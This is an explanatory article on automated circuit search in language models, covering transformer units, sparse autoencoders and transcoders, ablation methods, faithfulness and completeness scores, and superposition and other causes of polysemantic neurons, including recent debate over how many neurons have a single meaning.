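# Neuron-level circuit search in language models and the problem of polysemantic units

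## What units can a circuit search choose from?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computation inside it. Nobody can explain a language model just by reading its billions of weights, so researchers usually take one narrow behaviour at a time and look for the small part of the network that produces it, called a circuit. Automated circuit search uses an algorithm to do most of this work. The algorithm estimates how much each component contributes to the behaviour and keeps the components that contribute most.

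A circuit search algorithm needs a list of components to choose from. A researcher can list a few hundred large blocks, several hundred thousand single neurons, or the entries of a dictionary that a second network learned from the language model. The choice is contentious because the units that the architecture supplies are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) define the opposite, a monosemantic neuron, as one that activates for exactly one feature, but warn that much depends on what one counts as a single feature.

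### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Much circuit research describes the rest of the computation in terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running sum, called the residual stream. Every layer reads the current sum through a linear projection, computes something from it, and adds the result back. What one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

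Each layer adds to the stream twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP (multilayer perceptron):

r(i) = r(i−1) + attention(i) + MLP(i)

Attention moves information between positions. Each head computes weights over the tokens so far, collects information from the positions with high weight, and writes it to the residual stream at the current position. Standard code stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this product equals a sum with one term per head. A single head can therefore serve as a unit, because a researcher can delete its term without changing the others.

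The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the stream vector x into a longer list of hidden numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the list back down to the width of the stream. Most recent models use a gated form, one of several that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed:

MLP(x) = W_down ( σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

The three W's are weight matrices, σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. An MLP neuron is one entry of the list inside the outer brackets. Neuron number n has the activation

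a_n = σ(g_n) · u_n

where g_n and u_n are the n-th entries of W_gate x and W_up x. The n-th column of W_down fixes the direction in which the neuron writes, and the activation fixes how far. The MLP output is the sum of all these contributions.

A gated neuron can be strongly active in two ways, because u_n may be positive or negative. For large positive g_n, the usual choices of σ return roughly g_n, so the activation is close to g_n u_n, which equals ¼[(g_n + u_n)² − (g_n − u_n)²]. A large positive activation therefore requires an input along the sum of the neuron's two input directions, and a large negative activation requires an input along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, accordingly count each neuron as two units, one per sign. These units have almost perpendicular input directions and exactly opposite output directions,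 so there is no reason to expect one description to fit both.

### Neurons and other coordinates

The word "neuron" is also used more loosely, which has caused some confusion. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that it can refer to a single dimension of any activation in the network. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. The "neurons" in its circuits are therefore coordinates of MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, not MLP neurons as defined by the equation above.

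Only some of these coordinates form what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, where some aspect of the architecture encourages features to line up with individual coordinates. Rotating everything the layers write to the residual stream, and undoing the rotation in every matrix that reads from it, turns each coordinate of every MLP output into a mixture of the old ones. The model's predictions stay the same, apart from a small effect of the normalisation step before each layer, so the architecture gives no reason to prefer the old coordinates to the new.

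Neuron activations can't be rotated in the same way without changing what the layer computes. For example, if two neurons use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and their inputs are (1, −1), their outputs are (1, 0). Rotating those outputs by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), but rotating the inputs first and then applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0). For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues think single neurons are more likely to mean something on their own than single coordinates of the stream.

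The MLP nonlinearity makes features more likely to align with single neurons, but several features can still align with the same one. Elhage and colleagues listed reasons for optimism about MLP neurons, but reported that in practice they could seldom form hypotheses about them. The exception was neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

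The claim that the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary also needs a small correction. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values, which should not happen if the coordinates were arbitrary. When they trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers, the extreme values vanished from the stream and the models performed as well as those without the rotation. They mainly suspected Adam, the optimizer, because it rescales each weight's update separately, but they did not consider the question settled.

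De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared 12 language models by pairing each coordinate in one model with its best-correlated coordinate in another. The average correlation was 0.27 in the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation, and it was higher in the original coordinates in all 12 pairings. So the coordinates of the residual stream carry some meaning of their own, but a gap of 0.02 is weak grounds for treating them as units of explanation.

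### Circuits and the units in them

A model's computation forms a graph whose nodes are the chosen units and whose edges are the direct influences of one unit on another. A circuit is a subgraph with only the few nodes and edges that one behaviour needs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, since a neuron may matter only at the subject of a sentence.

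The coarsest unit in common use is a whole MLP block, followed by the attention head and then the much finer MLP neuron. Pythia-1b, a small open model with 16 layers, has 16 MLP blocks, 128 heads and 131,072 neurons. Searching fewer units takes less compute, but a circuit that contains a whole MLP block does not show what each of the block's 8,192 neurons does. Heads do not divide into similar units, because the vectors inside a head have no privileged basis and their coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream.

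At the fine end are learned features, which the architecture does not supply. Researchers train them on the model's activations, in the hope that each will stand for one concept. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a vector x from some point in the model as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x = Σ f_k(x) v_k + b + ε(x)

Each v_k is the fixed direction of a learned feature; f_k(x) is the feature's activation, which is zero for most features on any given input; b is a constant; and ε(x) is the error, the part of the vector that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total activation, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero. Marks and colleagues gave their SAEs 64 times as many features as the vector has dimensions, and the error still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. They allowed error terms as circuit nodes, so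 a circuit of SAE features may also include components that nobody has interpreted.

A transcoder has a similar form and a different target. It takes the input h of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc),  MLP(h) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is the list of feature activations, again mostly zeros, and f is a simple nonlinearity such as ReLU. The experiments in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) use transcoders with 163,840 features per layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains the advantage over an SAE. An SAE describes activations at one point in the network, so it cannot show how an MLP maps inputs to outputs in general. The transcoder's weights connect input to output directly and are the same for every prompt. But the transcoder is a substitute for the layer, so a finding about it holds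 for the original model only as far as the two agree.

### The agreement task

Much of the evidence about these units comes from one piece of English grammar. After "The parents", a competent model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". Each such prompt has a counterfactual partner that differs only in the number of the subject, here "The parent", after which "is" should win. The usual measure is the logit difference:

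m = logit("are") − logit("is")

Anything that raises both verbs' logits equally cancels out. A logit difference of 4.0 means the model gives "are" about 55 times the probability of "is", because e⁴ is about 55. Harder versions of the task put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or a whole clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". Arora and colleagues' algorithm selects units using 300 pairs of prompts for each version, and they test the result on 40 further pairs.

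Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, explain why subject-verb agreement is a good test case. The rule is simple, but simple statistics over neighbouring words cannot solve the task, because any amount of text may separate the subject from its verb. The rule also determines roughly what a circuit has to do: register the subject's number, carry that information to the position where the verb comes next, and make the matching verb form more likely there. Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions, so they must do the second step, and neurons are natural candidates for the other two.

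### Ablation

To test whether a unit matters, researchers replace its activation with another value and measure how the logit difference changes. The result can depend on the replacement value. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 6.0 on "The parents" and 1.0 on "The parent", with an average of 3.5 over a balanced set of prompts.

Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0. This is easy, but the neuron may almost never take that value on real text, and the model may then fail for reasons unrelated to grammar. Mean ablation sets it to 3.5, which erases whether this particular subject is singular or plural but keeps whatever all the prompts have in common, such as the need for a verb. Counterfactual ablation, often called activation patching, sets it to 1.0, the value from the partner prompt. Because that prompt has the opposite answer, this pushes the model towards "is" instead of only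 removing the information about the subject.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, chose mean ablation while acknowledging its main drawbacks: it can put the model in states that never arise naturally, affect performance unpredictably, and remove variation the model may depend on. In their early experiments, activation patching made good scores easier to reach, but the circuits were less complete and they found them unsatisfying. A plausible reason is that the two prompts in a pair are nearly identical except for whether the subject is singular or plural. Patching doesn't disturb the units that handle the shared part, so a circuit can omit them without lowering its score.

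Choosing which units to ablate is a separate problem. When there are too many to try one by one, most methods estimate each unit's effect from gradients.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Two scores then grade the circuit as a whole. Write m(M) for the average logit difference of the full model, m(∅) for its value when every unit under study is ablated, m(C) for its value when only the circuit C keeps its normal activations, and m(M∖C) for its value when the circuit alone is ablated. Then

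faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, and ablating everything leaves 0.5. The circuit alone gives 3.3, and the model without the circuit gives 0.85. Faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, and completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.1. The ideal values are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so a low completeness score is good despite the name.

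A circuit can score well on faithfulness but poorly on completeness when a model has more than one route to the same answer. A circuit that contains one route may reproduce the behaviour alone, yet the behaviour survives its removal because another route still produces the answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) includes such cases. It measured the probability of the correct next word in short stories. At 20 neurons, the circuits for 14 of 16 prompts had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but only 11 had a completeness (where lower is better) of 0.2 or less. Faithfulness can also rise above 1 when the units outside the circuit, on balance, suppress the answer.

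Both scores depend on which units count as "everything". Marks and colleagues, for example, measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards, because the earliest layers mostly handle particular words, which may differ between the test prompts and the prompts used to find the circuit. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both ablate the same parts of the model in the same way.

Yao and colleagues use two related measures, which they call necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the logit difference that disappears when the circuit is mean-ablated. With the numbers above it is (4.0 − 0.85) / 4.0, or about 0.79. This is less than the 0.9 one might expect from a completeness of 0.1, because completeness is measured from a floor of 0.5 rather than zero. To find sufficiency, they give the circuit its activations from the counterfactual prompt, leave the rest of the model alone,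 and measure how far the prediction moves towards the other verb. They prefer sufficiency to faithfulness because it is hard to say what the "rest" of a circuit is when the circuit is a single head.

### What a good unit has to offer

A circuit can score well just by being large. The entire model, taken as a circuit, has a faithfulness of exactly 1 and a completeness of exactly 0, but it explains nothing. A good unit must therefore make it possible to account for the behaviour with only a few of them. Comparing the number of units is only meaningful when the units are of similar size, since a single MLP block contains thousands of neurons.

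Someone also has to be able to describe what kind of text activates each unit and how the unit affects the output. This is difficult for polysemantic units. A neuron that responds to both plural subjects and chemical formulas, for example, has no short, accurate description. The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which models represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

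A description of a neuron's role should also hold on text not used in the search. If a neuron supports "are" after "The parents", it should do the same after "The secretaries near the cars" and after plural subjects in ordinary newspaper sentences. A neuron that does so only on the prompts used to select it may have an accurate label for those prompts but no consistent function in the model.

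## Why would one neuron respond to unrelated inputs?

Researchers first noticed the problem in networks that classify images. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, which described a neuron that fired for several unrelated kinds of picture. Neuroscientists study a similar phenomenon in brains and usually call it mixed selectivity.

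The best-known case comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The neuron is in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Olah and colleagues generated images that activate it as strongly as possible, and these contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They therefore rejected the idea that the neuron detects some subtle property the three share, such as a rounded outline. The neuron had already appeared in *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article that Olah co-wrote.

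Language models have similar neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

Neurons that respond to unrelated inputs make the connections in a circuit hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can examine them individually.

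Olah and colleagues found that one layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't be due to difficulty in telling them apart. Olah and colleagues proposed that the mixing, which they called superposition, saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can usually determine which one is present.

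### Rare features can share dimensions

Superposition is hard to test in a large model because nobody knows the full list of features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they chose themselves. Each input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

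h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

loss = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden space. The network reads the feature back by taking the dot product of the hidden vector h with this direction, adding the constant b_i, and applying the ReLU. The importance I_i sets how heavily the loss penalises mistakes on that feature.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent 20 features in five hidden dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network gave the five most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the other 15. As the features became rarer, the network represented more than five by letting their directions overlap. The less important features began to overlap first, and the most important ones followed at higher sparsity.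 A version without the ReLU represented only the top five, however rare the features were.

A feature can therefore have its own dimension, share one, or be dropped. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found the same three outcomes in a simpler model and derived the conditions for them. Sharing can be the best choice for features of middling importance if the average fourth power of a feature's value, divided by the square of its average second power, is more than 3. For example, if a feature is +1 or −1 on a fraction p of inputs, equally often, and otherwise 0, that ratio is 1/p, so sharing can be the best choice when the feature is active on less than a third of inputs.

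### Three features in two units

Suppose a network has two hidden units and three features, A, B and C, each either absent (0) or present (1). Two units leave room for only two perpendicular directions, but three directions fit at angles of 120 degrees:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is present, the hidden units hold (1, 0). The model reads B by taking the dot product of (1, 0) with B's direction, which gives −0.5. The ReLU turns this into 0, the correct value. C also comes out as 0, and A comes out as 1, so the reconstruction is perfect.

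| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | A before ReLU | B before ReLU | C before ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 is polysemantic. Its value is 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C, although the two features are unrelated.

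The arrangement fails when features occur together. When A and B are both present, the network reads each at half its true strength. When all three are present, the units hold the same values as for an empty input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that no method of reading the units could then recover the features.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 0.03% of inputs, and the average squared error from sharing is about 0.00015. Giving A and B a unit each and dropping C would raise the error to 0.01, about 66 times as much. If each feature were present half the time, the error would be 0.56 with sharing and only 0.50 with C dropped.

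Whether sharing is better than dropping a feature also depends on how important each feature is. If each feature is again present 1% of the time, but a mistake on C counts 1/200 as much as a mistake on A or B, dropping C gives an expected loss of 0.00005. Sharing gives a larger expected loss, about 0.0001, because A and B still lose accuracy whenever they coincide with another feature.

The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained settled into triangles like this one, as well as opposite pairs, pentagons and other regular shapes. The researchers thought these shapes were probably in part a quirk of the toy model, but they were more confident that real networks would also have superposition and a mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons.

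### Storing features and computing with them

The two hidden units in the example are like coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. Their space has no privileged basis, so which features a unit responds to is arbitrary. For instance, rotating the hidden space by 30 degrees gives unit 2 the values 0.5, 0.5 and −1 for A, B and C, and leaves the outputs unchanged.

The example shows how a residual stream could store more features than it has dimensions, but it doesn't show whether MLP neurons share features when they compute. An MLP layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so it could in principle unpack the features it needs, give each its own neuron, and write the results back in packed form.

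Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a network to output the absolute value of each feature. Absolute value needs a nonlinearity, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the direct solution uses two neurons per feature. With three features and six neurons, the network learned this solution. They then trained a network with 100 features and only 40 neurons. Each neuron represented a single feature when the features were common, but when they were rare enough, neurons represented several features and the network still computed useful approximations.

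At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. Many others had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for one or more lesser features. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main feature, so looking only at those would make the neuron seem more monosemantic than it is.

Later experiments suggest that shared computation is harder to obtain than shared storage. Shi and colleagues review a series that began with Braun and colleagues (2025), who trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rare features. The network achieved a lower loss than it would have by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, apparently because features shared neurons. But Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the set-up accidentally added a linear mixture of the features to the target,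 and the advantage disappeared when they removed it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the task without the mixture. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. When they raised errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

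In theory, a network can also store many more features than it can compute. A layer of width m can store a number of features that grows exponentially with m, provided few are active at once. Adler and Shavit (2024) studied a family of tasks in which a network must report whether particular pairs of features are both present. A network of fixed depth and numerical precision can compute at most about m²/log m outputs if it must be configurable for any task in the family. A specialised network may need fewer neurons than this limit implies.

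Being able to read many features from MLP activations is weak evidence that the model computes with them. Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved that the AND of every pair of input features can be read, to a good approximation, from the activations of suitable untrained MLPs with random weights.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs even when the layer has no more features than neurons, because each feature may be spread over several neurons. Suppose "plural subject" has the direction (0.71, 0.71) in two neurons and "past tense" has (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so a 45-degree rotation gives each feature its own coordinate. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, notes that this can happen even in a privileged basis. If this were the main cause, a circuit search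 over suitably rotated coordinates would find smaller circuits than a search over neurons, and nobody would need a dictionary with more entries than the layer has neurons.

The way language models are trained may itself favour neurons with several meanings. Bricken and colleagues tried to eliminate superposition by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single on/off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which determines a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, so this polysemantic solution has a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

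A neuron of this kind writes the same vector whichever of its features is present. Splitting it into finer units would therefore reveal no finer computation in it, and a circuit that includes the whole neuron is accurate. The model needs other neurons to distinguish between those features. This argument depends on cross-entropy, the standard loss for next-token prediction. Bricken and colleagues note that squared error, which the toy models use, need not have the same effect.

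Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, argue that random starting weights sometimes make one neuron the best match for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both matches. *Incidental polysemanticity*, their preliminary report on the same work, derives how often this should happen in a toy model that penalises total activation. With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, any two features have a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting out on the same neuron, so about 50 of the roughly 500,000 pairs should do so. If their weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one leaves the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU zeroes out the interference and both stay. About 25 neurons should therefore end up polysemantic despite the spare capacity, and the expected number falls to one only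 at about 250,000 neurons. Their experiments matched the predicted trend.

This result depends on two properties of the toy model. The first is that its training data never contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron did not hurt performance. One commenter on the report predicted that the effect would shrink considerably or vanish if features sometimes coincided. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that this was worth testing, but expected most unrelated features to coincide very rarely in practice. The second is the activation penalty that pushes each feature onto a single neuron, which they acknowledged real models seldom use. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) provides separate evidence that starting conditions matter. Giving neurons a negative average bias before training produced networks about as monosemantic as the best ones trained with an activation penalty, with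 a lower loss on the task.

If features share neurons by accident, circuits should be small, because most features would still sit on one neuron each. Retraining a model from different random weights should also pair up different features. Under superposition, the pairings could be more regular, since Elhage and colleagues found that which features share dimensions depends strongly on which ones tend to occur together.

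Training noise is another possible cause. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, encourages a network to keep copies of a feature in several neurons, and those copies may have to share neurons with other features. Ablating one copy would change little, so a search that tests neurons one at a time could miss them all.

Some representations don't give each feature its own direction. A model might place the days of the week at equal intervals around a circle in the plane of two neurons, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). Each neuron would respond to several days, and identifying the day would require both. Zeroing the second neuron would move Tuesday to (0.62, 0), a weaker version of Monday, instead of erasing it, so a search over single neurons would misjudge what each one contributes. Shi and colleagues cite studies of trained language models in which some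 quantities lie along curves and some concepts span several dimensions, though nobody knows how common this is.

Neurons can also respond to combinations of features because the computation requires it. An MLP with ordinary ReLU neurons can approximate the product of x and y by computing ¼(x + y)² and subtracting ¼(x − y)². A neuron that contributes to the first term responds to large x and to large y, so it looks polysemantic if x and y are varied separately, even though the layer has enough room to represent both. A search over neurons would pick the right units here, but they would be hard to describe.

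Inputs may sometimes seem unrelated only because the observer has missed what they share. "Furniture", "rice" and "advice" are all mass nouns, which take a singular verb, so a neuron that fires on all three may be detecting that category rather than mixing household goods, food and conversation. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a related source of error, which is that inputs that appear to express different concepts may contain the same word. A neuron that fires on river banks and on savings banks may only be detecting the word "bank". In these cases the neuron is a good unit for a circuit, and an accurate description of it would also predict when it fires on new text.

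### Ablating a shared neuron affects other behaviours

A circuit search measures what happens to one behaviour. If a neuron in the circuit has other functions, ablating it disrupts those too, and the search cannot detect this unless its prompts involve those functions.

In the three-feature example, let B be "plural subject" and C be "chemical formula". A search on agreement prompts, where C never occurs, correctly selects unit 2, because setting it to zero cuts the reading of B from 1 to 0.25. In a chemistry text, the same ablation cuts the reading of C from 1 to 0.25 and raises the reading of B from 0 to 0.25, so the network can no longer distinguish a plural subject from a chemical formula.

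Mean ablation can do more damage. If half the agreement prompts have plural subjects, unit 2 averages 0.43 across all the agreement prompts. Setting unit 2 to that value on the chemistry text gives a reading of 0.63 for B and zero for C, so the network represents a plural subject where there is only a formula. Researchers will miss this if they compute faithfulness and completeness scores only on agreement prompts.

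The effects of ablating a polysemantic neuron should depend on why it is polysemantic. When superposition spreads each feature over many neurons, ablating one neuron weakens many features slightly. When two features have ended up on one neuron by accident, ablating it removes both. If the neuron represents one unfamiliar concept, ablating it should harm only what depends on that concept. For example, ablating the mass-noun neuron might harm verb agreement after "rice" and "advice", but nothing unrelated.

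Some neurons may exist mainly to limit interference. In the absolute-value network, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that respond strongly to one feature and weakly to another, for example with input weights of 2 and −½ and output weights of ½ and 2. Each feature's own output is correct. An input of 1 on the first feature gives 2 × ½ = 1, but it also adds an unwanted 2 × 2 = 4 to the second feature's output. Another neuron cancels this by pushing that output below zero, where the ReLU removes it. A search on prompts that contain only the second feature would leave the cancelling neuron out of the circuit because it does nothing there, but ablating it would cause large errors whenever the first feature appeared.

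A shared neuron can look monosemantic on a narrow task. In the toy networks, features that often occur together tended to have nearly perpendicular directions, and interference tended to be between features that rarely occur together. If the same is true of language models, most of a neuron's other features will be absent from the prompts for any one task, and a researcher could accurately describe the neuron's role in that task without knowing about them. Elhage and colleagues warned that such a local description is not enough to support claims about a model's behaviour in general, including claims about safety.

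Evidence about how much overlap there is in real models is harder to interpret. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations for each class in several datasets. For positive and negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset, the two sets overlapped by more than 60%, when about 30% would be expected by chance. Ablating one set would therefore also disturb many neurons in the other. But positive and negative reviews share most of their vocabulary and subject matter, so the overlap doesn't show that these neurons respond to unrelated inputs.

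## How many neurons have more than one meaning?

In 2023 a project at OpenAI explained 1.7% of the neurons in one language model. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had started that project, estimated that about 90% of the units in a newer model have one main job. The two figures differ mostly because they measure different things.

To count neurons with a single meaning, researchers need a rule for what a single meaning is. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 ICML paper, separates five rules in current use. Depending on the rule, a unit has a single meaning if it fires on a coherent set of inputs, if it reliably detects a particular concept, if a short plain-language description covers its behaviour, if it plays a single causal role, or if nobody can split it into smaller parts. The same unit can pass under one rule and fail under another. For example, Bricken and colleagues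 imagined an on/off neuron that fires for two unrelated features and writes the same vector for both, so it has one causal role but no coherent set of inputs.

### Strong activations and ordinary ones

To describe a neuron, a researcher usually runs the model on a large collection of documents, records the neuron's activation at every token, and collects the passages where the activation is highest. A person or another language model then writes a sentence describing what those passages have in common.

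Feucht and Bau (2024) argue in *Neuron Interpretation* that single neurons might be meaningful inputs for later layers, since each layer of a network takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. This argument is weaker for a transformer, because later layers read the residual stream, where the contributions of all the neurons are added together.

Top-activating text can give a misleading picture of what a neuron usually does. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 8 on chemical formulas and about 3 on plural subjects, which are ten times as common. The top passages will all contain formulas, so the neuron will look like a clean detector of chemistry. But plural subjects make up 10 of every 11 tokens on which the neuron is active, and 79% of its total activation. A circuit search on subject-verb agreement could correctly select this neuron even though its label would be "chemical formulas".

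Many neurons in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks responded strongly to one feature and weakly to another. Whether such a neuron counts as having one meaning or two depends on how weak an activation must be before the researcher ignores it.

### Scoring a description by its predictions

The OpenAI project replaced the human reader with GPT-4, a large language model, and added a test. GPT-4 first read top-activating passages and wrote a description of the neuron. It then saw only the description and some text, and guessed how active the neuron would be at each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the guesses s and the true activations a over all the tokens t:

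ρ = Σ (s_t − s̄)(a_t − ā) / √[ Σ (s_t − s̄)² · Σ (a_t − ā)² ]

A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation to it. The square of the score is the share of the activation's variance that the guesses account for, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to about half.

The choice of text matters here too. Suppose the neuron above is described as "chemical formulas", and the simulator guesses 1 on every formula and 0 elsewhere. On a sample of ten tokens with three formulas, three plural subjects and four tokens that leave the neuron at zero, the description scores 0.93. On 1,000 tokens in more natural proportions, with two formulas and 20 plural subjects, it scores 0.65. It therefore passes a threshold of 0.7 on the first sample and fails on the second.

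A low score does not show that a neuron has several meanings, because GPT-4 may have missed the pattern, or described it well and then failed to apply the description. A high score doesn't prove a single meaning either, since one description scored 0.93 even though it omitted the plural subjects.

The other common method is an audit, in which a person or a model reads text samples at various levels of a neuron's activation and judges how well one explanation fits them. Bricken and colleagues had a human rater score neurons from their one-layer model alongside learned features, without knowing which was which. They drew the samples from the whole range of activations and considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0.

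### The counts of 2023

Gurnee and colleagues started with concepts and looked for neurons that matched them. Their method, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to detect a feature, such as whether a passage is in French, from the activations of only k neurons. With k = 1, the classifier does well only if one neuron tracks the feature closely. If it does well only with a larger k, the information is spread over several neurons. They probed for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

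In early layers, the researchers found that sparse combinations of neurons represented many features in superposition. A single neuron might respond to many unrelated phrases, and it took several neurons together to identify one phrase, such as "social security". In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to one broad property of the context, such as its language. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, although this varied between features.

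Sparse probing can't provide an overall count because it finds only the neurons that match a feature on the researchers' list. OpenAI's 1.7% comes much closer, since the project described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, 5,203 of them had a GPT-4 description that captured over half of the variance. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) reports that this was the project's most generous measure.

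In 2023, GPT-4 could not describe the remaining 98.3% of neurons well enough for GPT-4 itself to simulate them. Some of these neurons have several meanings, but others have one meaning that the model missed.

### Reading the cat and car neuron again

Cammarata also co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that made famous the neuron responding to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. On 15 October 2026 his employer, the interpretability company Goodfire, published his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he argued that he and much of the field had misread the standard examples of polysemantic neurons.

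His main example is that same neuron, which he now describes as a detector of V shapes. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both contain this shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that the neuron also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that it fires for pool tables but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

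These cases are good evidence for the new reading, because a neuron that combined only cats and cars would not be expected to respond to flames or pool tables. But a V shape alone does not explain the whiskers, eyes and fur that had led Olah and colleagues to reject a shared outline. According to HeadTopics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape underlying both.

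With that revision, the neuron partly fits both accounts, since it seems to respond to pointed shapes in general and to cats and cars in particular.

The essay extends the argument to other neurons in InceptionV1. In passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, Cammarata counts more than 100 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If he is right, at least some of the mixing of dogs and cars that Olah and colleagues attribute to superposition has a function, because a dog and a car can face the same way. He also recommends that anyone stuck on a neuron try describing it without using groups of nouns.

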